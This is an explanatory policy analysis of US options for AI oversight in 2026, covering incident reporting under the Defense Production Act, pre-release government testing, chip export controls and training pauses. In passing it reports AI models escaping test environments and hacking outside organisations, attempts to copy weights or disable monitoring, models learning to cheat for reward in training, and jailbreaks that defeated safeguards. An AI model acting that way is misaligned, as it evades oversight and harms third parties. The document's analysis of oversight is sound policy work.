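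The fines are trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power. A person who wilfully refuses to comply with section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for an organisation to $200,000. The threat of prison probably matters more to executives, although prosecutors would have to prove that the failure to comply was wilful. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order risks penalties for contempt.

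A company that ignores a section 6(b) order faces a penalty of a few hundred dollars a day, but only after the FTC has given it notice and 30 more days to comply. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, though it can impose serious penalties on one that breaks an earlier settlement, as it did when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019.

None of these duties is permanent. A president can withdraw a section 705 survey at any time, and a new FTC majority can drop a study. A legislature can instead set the fines, protections and duration in a statute, as California and the European Union have done for some AI reporting duties.

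### A 24-hour duty to report incidents

BIS's proposed rule would have been far too slow for an agency that wants developers to report within 24 hours whenever a model acts outside its authorised scope, for instance by breaking into a computer system its operators had not told it to touch. A company that notified BIS on April 15 and received questions the same day would have had until May 15 to answer, so BIS might have learned of a mid-January incident four months after it happened.

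The agency's best option is a new Commerce regulation under section 705, which could cover every American developer above a chosen size. It would have to define incidents more narrowly, though. If a coding assistant edits a file the user told it to leave alone, it has acted outside its authorised scope, but the incident has no plausible connection to national defence. Such reports would also make the serious ones harder to find. Commerce could limit the duty to unauthorised access to outside systems, attempts to copy model weights, and attempts to disable monitoring. These have a fairly direct link to protecting critical infrastructure, which the DPA includes in its definition of national defence. The 24 hours should start when the company discovers the incident, because a company cannot wilfully fail to report something it does not know about.

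Commerce would also need a valid approval number from the White House budget office, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks one. BIS had planned to reuse the approval it already had for its industry surveys, but that might be harder for a permanent incident hotline.

The duty would last until a president withdrew it or the DPA expired. It could arguably last longer, because section 705 allows the president to collect information while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But section 705 is one of the provisions that expire, so a company could argue that the two extra years expire with it. A safer backup may be the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, a defence procurement provision that has almost the same wording but doesn't depend on the DPA's expiry date. The president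 could use it only to administer certain chapters on defence industry and procurement, so it would suit a reporting duty on military suppliers better than one on developers in general.

Other existing powers would reach fewer companies:

| Power | Who would have to report | For how long | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) order | The companies it names | As long as the order runs | Penalties start only after a 30-day notice |
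| FTC section 5 settlement | One company | Often 20 years | The FTC needs a case against the company first |
| Federal contract | Contractors that accept the term | The life of the contract | A company can decline the work |
| Export licence condition | A company that needs the licence | The life of the licence | It depends on an export or foreign access |

Commerce has already used export controls on an AI developer. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce often attaches conditions to export licences, and prompt incident reports could be one of them. But it would have to set that condition company by company, and a developer that kept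 its models away from foreigners would not have to report.

In 2022, Congress passed a statute on reporting cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If an AI model broke into a power company's systems, the law would require the power company to report it, but might not require the model's developer to report anything. The law has been slow to take effect. More than three years after Congress passed it, the agency had yet to issue the final rule and planned to do so by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025).

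An agency that needs incident reports soon should therefore start with a narrow section 705 rule and ask Congress for a statute at the same time. The agency would need the statute in order to require reports on incidents with no link to defence, or to publish reports over a company's objection.

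## Testing models before release

Officials learn from a report only what the developer knows about its model and chooses to include. They have to test the model to find dangers the developer missed or left out. The American and British governments both test models by agreement with developers, and neither needed a new law to start.

### How testing by agreement works

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop notes in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But the Commerce Department set it up within NIST, which already had a statutory mission to develop measurements and standards for technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, also without a vote.

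OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. They agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to collaborate on research into the models' risks. NIST has announced its agreements but does not appear to have published their full terms, so outsiders cannot tell how early a developer must hand over a model, or whether it must hand over every one.

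Rishi Sunak's government set up Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 within the science and technology department. Ministers can generally create such a team with money that Parliament has already approved, so it needed no Act of Parliament. Developers voluntarily give it early access to models, which it tests for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he planned to make the companies' agreements legally binding, which would require legislation.

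Evaluators who find a danger tell the developer, which then decides what to do. In 2024, for example, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American evaluators tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings in November. The release was defensible because other models had similar weaknesses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far less capable than current models, but the institutes could not have blocked it even if it had been reckless.

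Anthropic was much more cautious with Mythos in April 2026. It decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave access to selected organisations so that they could protect their systems. According to Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), the UK institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours. The result supported Anthropic's decision, but the company was free to decide otherwise.

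### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's June order created a second testing arrangement, run by national security agencies. In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design this arrangement, in consultation with other officials. It works in three steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
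2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model while they are still building it.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

Trump's order contains no other definition of a covered frontier model. Biden's order set a public threshold of 10^26 operations, so developers could work out in advance whether they had to report. Under Trump's order, they have to ask the NSA. There is a decent argument for this secrecy, because published cyber tests could reveal what the NSA knows and let developers train their models to pass.

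The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure that get it early to strengthen their defences. Some press and law-firm summaries instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release, which might happen much later. The order sets a maximum period but no minimum, so a developer that offered access for two days would be within its terms.

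A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The version Trump signed in June shortened the window but was otherwise nearly identical. The only other notable change BGR found was that the agencies must also consult the commerce secretary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats the cut as a concession to industry, which is probably right. A future president could restore the 90-day window just as easily, but could not make any developer accept it.

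A White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the agencies finished the framework by the deadline. It is less clear how far they have carried it out. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the test metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. OpenAI's statement about Astra is the main public evidence that a developer has used the process.

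In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. The president could adopt both ideas without Congress.

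### The accord and the embedded evaluators

The White House Accord of September 29 is mainly about how companies check themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and keep them from hacking other systems;
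- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor comes closest to doing CAISI's work, but reports to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing, so a company could hire a demanding auditor or an undemanding one.

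There is little public evidence that the signatories have carried out the accord. None of the six companies appears to have published an audit under it. Most already had internal controls and some outside testing, so it is hard to tell what the accord has changed.

The pledge to host embedded evaluators is more specific. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would do this on its own and provide desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to an AP report carried in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

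Embedded evaluators could see things that CAISI would miss when testing a nearly finished model, such as how staff respond to a warning during training or how the company uses a model internally months before release. Their usefulness would depend largely on who chooses them, who pays them, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that such a team has started work.

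### The case for keeping tests voluntary

Testing agreements can be faster to set up than rules. The agencies designed the June framework in two months, whereas Biden's officials took more than ten to propose a rule that covered only reporting. An agency that tests by agreement can also change its methods whenever the models change, without the notice and comment that a new rule usually requires.

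Ball and Frazier make the fullest argument for voluntary review. They think a president lacks the authority to force developers into a review, and does not need it if the aim is to prepare for cyberattacks. Under their plan, a developer would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical systems, it would tell CISA. CISA's director could then use the existing federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help local governments and companies find and fix their weaknesses.

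An advantage of this plan is that it puts a bad test result to use even if the developer releases the model anyway. Its weakness is that the director could use the fund only after concluding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong cyber capabilities would probably qualify, but a sceptical lawyer could answer that a general increase in risk is not a specific incident.

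The government also has expertise that companies cannot easily get elsewhere. NSA staff know about vulnerabilities and foreign hacking methods that they cannot share with a developer, so only they can build some of the most realistic tests. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that the June order adds this classified evaluation to Commerce's earlier arrangements. Since 2024, Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, to test what information its models can provide about building one. Together they developed a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

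Testing a model before release goes better when the developer wants to help. Its engineers can explain a strange result or point the evaluators to a capability they had not thought to test. If the evaluators could block the release, the company's lawyers would have good reason to limit that help to what the law required.

Developers also have selfish reasons to cooperate. Ball and Frazier describe the bad publicity a company would face if it skipped federal testing and cyberattacks followed, or if it released a powerful hacking model days before an election. They add that voluntary testing is the approach most likely to prevent mandatory testing. This second incentive only works while developers think Congress might pass a mandatory testing law, so people campaigning for one also strengthen the voluntary system.

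### Where voluntary testing falls short

A developer can refuse to take part without the public ever finding out. No refusal under the June framework is publicly known, but some may have gone unreported. In Britain, Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not let the UK institute test their newest models before release, although they had backed such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Anthropic did give the institute early access to a new model in June 2024.

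Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, accepts that Anthropic behaved well over Mythos, but argues in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the country cannot count on every developer to do the same. His concern is reasonable because the developers most likely to refuse are those that have something to hide or are desperate to catch up.

Testers can also get access too late or for too short a time. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes warned that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either might have changed their conclusions. Finding nothing in two weeks of testing is much weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in three months. The 90-day window in the May draft would have helped if developers had been willing to use all of it.

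The June framework is also narrow because it tests only cyber capabilities. CAISI and the UK institute test for other dangers, including biological weapons, but they too concentrate on models close to release. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before models reached that stage. In July, OpenAI's model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments. A government test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, but an embedded evaluator might have noticed the weak containment.

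The framework also gives the government no power to delay a release, but in June the government used another power to get a model withdrawn. Ten days after Trump signed his order, Commerce imposed its export licence requirement on foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing applies only to the section containing it, and another section preserves the agencies' existing legal powers.

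According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a reported method of getting past the models' guardrails triggered the restrictions. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. White House officials first insisted that the company guarantee nobody could get past its guardrails, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, Commerce restored Mythos access for about 100 organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Mills reports that all the restrictions ended on June 30.

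A president therefore has more power over releases than the voluntary framework implies, but it is a poor substitute for a review. Commerce stepped in only after Anthropic had begun to offer the models. It could cut off American users only because Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from foreign ones. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. Congress had set no standard for deciding when a model was safe enough to return, so officials negotiated one.

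Finally, either side can end the tests. A developer can decline to renew its agreement, and a commerce secretary could close CAISI or give its staff other work. Members of Congress have proposed two measures that would make it harder for a president to abandon the tests, though developers would remain free to leave. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require a process for voluntary agreements on classified or unclassified tests.

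### What the American AI Security Act would add

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make government tests compulsory. They announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026, and introduced it on November 10. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. A developer would then go through a review before it first released a covered model, and again before it deployed a substantially modified version:

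1. The developer gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The NSA has 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may extend the review by another 30 days.
3. The developer can generally deploy the model once it has implemented the NSA's recommendations.
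4. If the government fails to complete the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Officials could do some of this already, at least with willing developers.

| Part of the bill | What existing authority allows | What only Congress can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information on training, tests and plans | Reports under section 705 of the DPA, for a defence purpose and while the section is in force | A duty that does not depend on the DPA |
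| NSA access to the model | Access by agreement; compelled access is doubtful | A clear duty to hand over every covered model |
| A review of 30 days, plus 30 more | A review of any length the developer accepts | A ban on release while the review continues |
| NSA recommendations | Advice, with export controls as a threat where foreigners have access | A duty to follow the recommendations before release |
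| Release if the government is late | Nothing needed, since developers are free to release | A limit on the new power to delay |

Whether officials can already compel access to a model is the closest legal question. Section 705 of the DPA lets them inspect a company's property as well as its records, and a government lawyer could argue that model weights are property and that testing them is a form of inspection. Ball and Frazier read the power more narrowly, as a means of finding weak points in the supply chains that defence depends on. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the DPA. A president could try the argument in an emergency, but it would be a risky basis for a permanent testing programme, because developers would have strong reason to sue rather than hand over their most valuable asset.

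The ban on release clearly needs a new statute, for the same reasons that a licence for large training runs does. No existing law provides for it, and courts would very probably treat it as a major question. A statute that explicitly authorised the ban would remove both obstacles.

A developer that wanted to publish its weights openly could still argue under the First Amendment that the NSA's review was a prior restraint on speech. The deadline and the automatic permission to release would help the government, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required officials who review speech in advance to decide within a short, fixed time and to allow prompt review by a court. But a judge might think 60 days is too long.

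The automatic permission also protects developers from an agency that delays a decision indefinitely. But if several developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA could not finish its reviews in time, the developers could lawfully deploy models that nobody in government had fully examined. Congress would have to fund enough evaluators for the ban to have much effect. Commerce would also need to define "substantial modification" carefully, because developers update their models often and a loose definition could overwhelm the reviewers with minor changes.

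The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again. Trump disclaimed mandatory preclearance in his own order and would probably veto the bill. Without a vote, he or a successor could extend the voluntary framework to chemical and biological weapons and ask for a minimum period of access.

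## Controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Act explicitly lets the department require export licenses and attaches few procedural conditions, so agencies can act more freely on chips than on any other major AI safety measure. For example, officials can stop a chipmaker from selling to China by sending it a letter, but they need a developer's cooperation to test its models.

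ECRA avoids most of the problems that make other laws a doubtful basis for regulating AI. Under the Act, the president "shall control" exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. He does not have to declare an emergency first, and the Act has no expiry date. A shipment of chips is not speech, so the First Amendment is hardly an obstacle. A major questions challenge to an ordinary chip rule would be weak, because Congress passed the Act to restrict exports that could help a foreign military.

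The Act's statement of policy, which is also in the U.S. Code, calls for controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. In practice, officials decide whether a chip rule meets that standard.

### The tools

BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs these controls, has four main tools:

- The Commerce Control List describes more than 3,000 kinds of item, according to LawAI, and the destinations for which each needs a licence. Advanced AI chips are on it.
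- The Entity List names foreign companies and people that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- End-use controls require a licence when the exporter knows that an item is meant for a prohibited purpose, such as building missiles.
- "Is informed" letters tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports because BIS sees a risk of prohibited use.

The United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on certain American technology, software or equipment. Its controls can therefore cover Nvidia's advanced chips, even though most of them are made in Taiwan.

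BIS can also skip most of the procedure that slows other agencies. With narrow exceptions, ECRA exempts BIS's export control work from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and take comments, and from the usual court review of agency actions. The president must tell one committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations, but neither committee can stop him. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, said a similar exemption in the earlier Export Administration Act made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit accepted that earlier exemption but noted that judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers.

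The US government can impose export controls on chips quickly. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia's regulatory filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022), described the requirement as "effective immediately". Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and its competitor AMD also reported new restrictions, according to Fortune (2022). BIS issued a general rule six weeks later, on October 7. Chinese buyers would have had months to stock up if BIS had been required to propose the rule and wait for comments first.

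### Where the power stops

All of these tools apply only when something foreign is involved, so Nvidia can deliver chips to an American developer's data centre in Texas without an export licence. The regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which allowed Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. They also require Americans to get a licence before supporting certain foreign activities, such as weapons programmes or advanced chip production in China. But they don't cover an American company that trains a model in the United States, with American staff and for American customers.

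Chip controls are therefore a good way to slow a foreign developer and a poor way to make an American one more careful.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. No chip, software or technical data has to reach the customer, so BIS used to advise cloud providers that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS's October 2023 rule restricted chip exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly among the top importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

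Commerce first tried to regulate rented chips under IEEPA, the emergency law on foreign transactions. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any deal that might let a customer train a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. The proposal also covered foreign firms that resell American cloud services, but not, for example, a Singaporean company renting out chips it had bought itself. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. In May 2025, BIS took the milder step of warning that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

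BIS went much further on November 16, 2026, when it released an interim final rule on remote access. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 334 of its newer B200s, would exceed that threshold. If the data centre won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows the threshold will be exceeded, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

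The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts providing restricted access must get a licence, and one already providing it has 90 days to get one. BIS scheduled the rule to take effect on publication, on November 19, two months before the comment deadline of January 19, 2027.

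The speed created some legal risk. The law firm WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that ECRA authorises everything in the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now also argues that its 2023 rule always covered rented chips, which is hard to reconcile with its advice to cloud providers.

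The requirement on exporters looks fairly safe from legal challenge, since an exporter ships physical chips and ECRA clearly lets BIS consider how the buyer will use them. The requirement on data centres that already hold chips is legally weaker. BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as a "transfer" within the foreign country, and its regulations define a transfer to include a change in use. But a judge could decide that the data centre has transferred nothing and is only selling a service. There may never be a lawsuit, because a company that depends on future shipments of American chips has good reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

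The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A president who wanted to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia would probably have to use IEEPA or ask Congress for a new power.

### Discretion in both directions

An administration is free to impose or loosen chip restrictions quickly. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exceptions for 18 close allies and partners and a cap for many other countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

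Most companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Just before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in the same document that created the remote access controls. A worldwide licensing system was therefore adopted and rescinded without a vote in Congress, and for its last 18 months it stayed in the regulations with no practical effect.

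In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In return, the government would receive 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. That condition raises a legal question, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

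The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes the figure from licensing records that Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. The records show 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

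None of those chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. It is unclear whether any shipped between May and the halt. Because a licence permits a sale but doesn't require it, the 880,000 figure is very poor evidence of how much computing power China gained, though it is good evidence of what Commerce was willing to allow. The figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Huang conceded under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, The Business Times reports, but he said the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

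The approvals seem inconsistent with the November rule. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that would rent Chinese companies the equivalent of 758 H200s, yet Commerce had approved the sale of more than a thousand times as many chips to Chinese buyers. This may be partly because different officials were in charge. In its announcement, BIS described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

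### Why critics turned to Congress

People who thought the H200 decision was reckless had almost no way to challenge it in court. ECRA's exemption protects a lenient licensing decision as much as a strict one, and a member of the public would struggle to show the personal harm that a lawsuit requires. They could wait for another president or ask Congress to limit the current president's choices.

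Lawmakers' first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, failed before the H200 decision. It would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the annual defence authorisation act in late 2025 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, then took up the AI OVERWATCH Act.

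Support grew sharply in November 2026, when Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, but Huang has testified that he never believed she was a spy. He resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Lau and colleagues also describe a New York Times investigation that found companies with links to Chinese military suppliers among the approved H200 customers. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23. Critics asked why it had taken so long, since Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

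The two main bills would limit the executive in different ways. The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a check on individual export licences, similar to the one Congress has over arms sales. Commerce would have had to notify congressional committees 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could then have blocked one by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version 42–2 in January 2026. Congress's power to block licences would have been limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and would usually want to if his own Commerce Department had chosen to grant the licence.

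The version now in negotiation is closer to a ban. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues had called the ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. This mechanism might later help governments verify an international agreement.

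| Decision | What the executive can do now | What the bills would change |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Approve or refuse | Refuse, for at least 18 months |
| Selling H200s to China | Approve or refuse | Possibly nothing, unless the final text keeps a check on individual licences |
| Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas | Restrict it, on disputed authority | A firmer legal basis, and less freedom to drop the restriction |
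| Tracking exported chips | Require it as a condition of a licence, or not | A duty to require it |

Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban as Eastland describes it would write his stated policy into law and prevent him from reversing it. It might still allow the H200 sales that turned many members of Congress against the current system.

### The fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act

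The bills' best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy. Congress passed ECRA as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks had his bill included in the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 act in July. The version the House passed had no comparable limits, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the bill.

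By December 4, 2026, the negotiators had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed. The three bills were very likely to become law, but the negotiators had not yet released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

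Congress has passed the NDAA, the annual defence bill, every year for half a century, and Trump wants the military spending in it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicts in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill. Before news of Scott's approval, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. His estimate now looks low, because these bills have survived negotiations, which the GAIN AI Act failed to do last year.

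Even after a ban is signed, Commerce officials would still affect how strict it is, because they would probably have to decide which new chips count as Blackwell-class and how hard to look for smuggling. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 could also end in mid-2028, while Trump is still in office.

### The case for leaving the choice to officials

Chip designs change faster than statutes do. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia altered its A100 and H100 to fall just outside the limits and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS restricted those too. It replaced its test of the speed of connections between chips with one based on "performance density", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, and waived the normal 30-day wait before the rule took effect. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, promised that if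 companies redesigned a chip around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS had taken a year, but Congress would probably have needed longer, and a technical limit fixed in a statute might have stayed out of date for several chip generations.

Officials can also bargain with export controls. A president might offer to relax a chip restriction if China loosens its limits on critical mineral exports, but the offer is worth little if a statute forbids it. Allies respond to the same kind of pressure, and the MATCH Act allows for this by having American officials negotiate with key allies before imposing controls on foreign equipment makers. But a president can also give up a security measure for too little in return, such as a 25% share of Nvidia's revenue, which does nothing to reduce the risk from the chips that earned it.

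Huang argues instead that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected market to improve its own chips. If he is right, the restrictions are a mistake whoever imposes them, though officials with discretion could correct it sooner.

The argument about changing technology supports letting BIS tighten the rules, but the argument about bargaining depends on being able to relax them. Congress could allow tightening and limit relaxation by setting minimum controls by statute and letting BIS add to them. This would let BIS act as quickly as it did in August 2022 and prevent a repeat of the H200 decision for any chip covered by those minimum controls, but it would give up some leverage over China.

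## Caps on training compute and pauses in development

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use for training. A cap or a government-ordered pause would go further than export controls by restricting what American companies do in their own data centres with chips they already own. Both would forbid private activity that is lawful today, which makes them very hard to impose without a vote.

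Advocates also use the word "pause" for milder steps. A company can stop its own training without anyone's permission, and several companies can agree to stop if they have protection from antitrust law. These steps don't need a new statute, but they can't bind a company that wants to continue.

### When one company stops

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI describes its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its pauses up to August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training where a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies traced some of their problems to RL environments, the simulated tasks used at this stage,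 because a model can learn to cheat or do harm for the reward.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | It reinstated faulty environments once staff had fixed them |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs continued under stricter controls |
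| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | The run restarted, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on October 1 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

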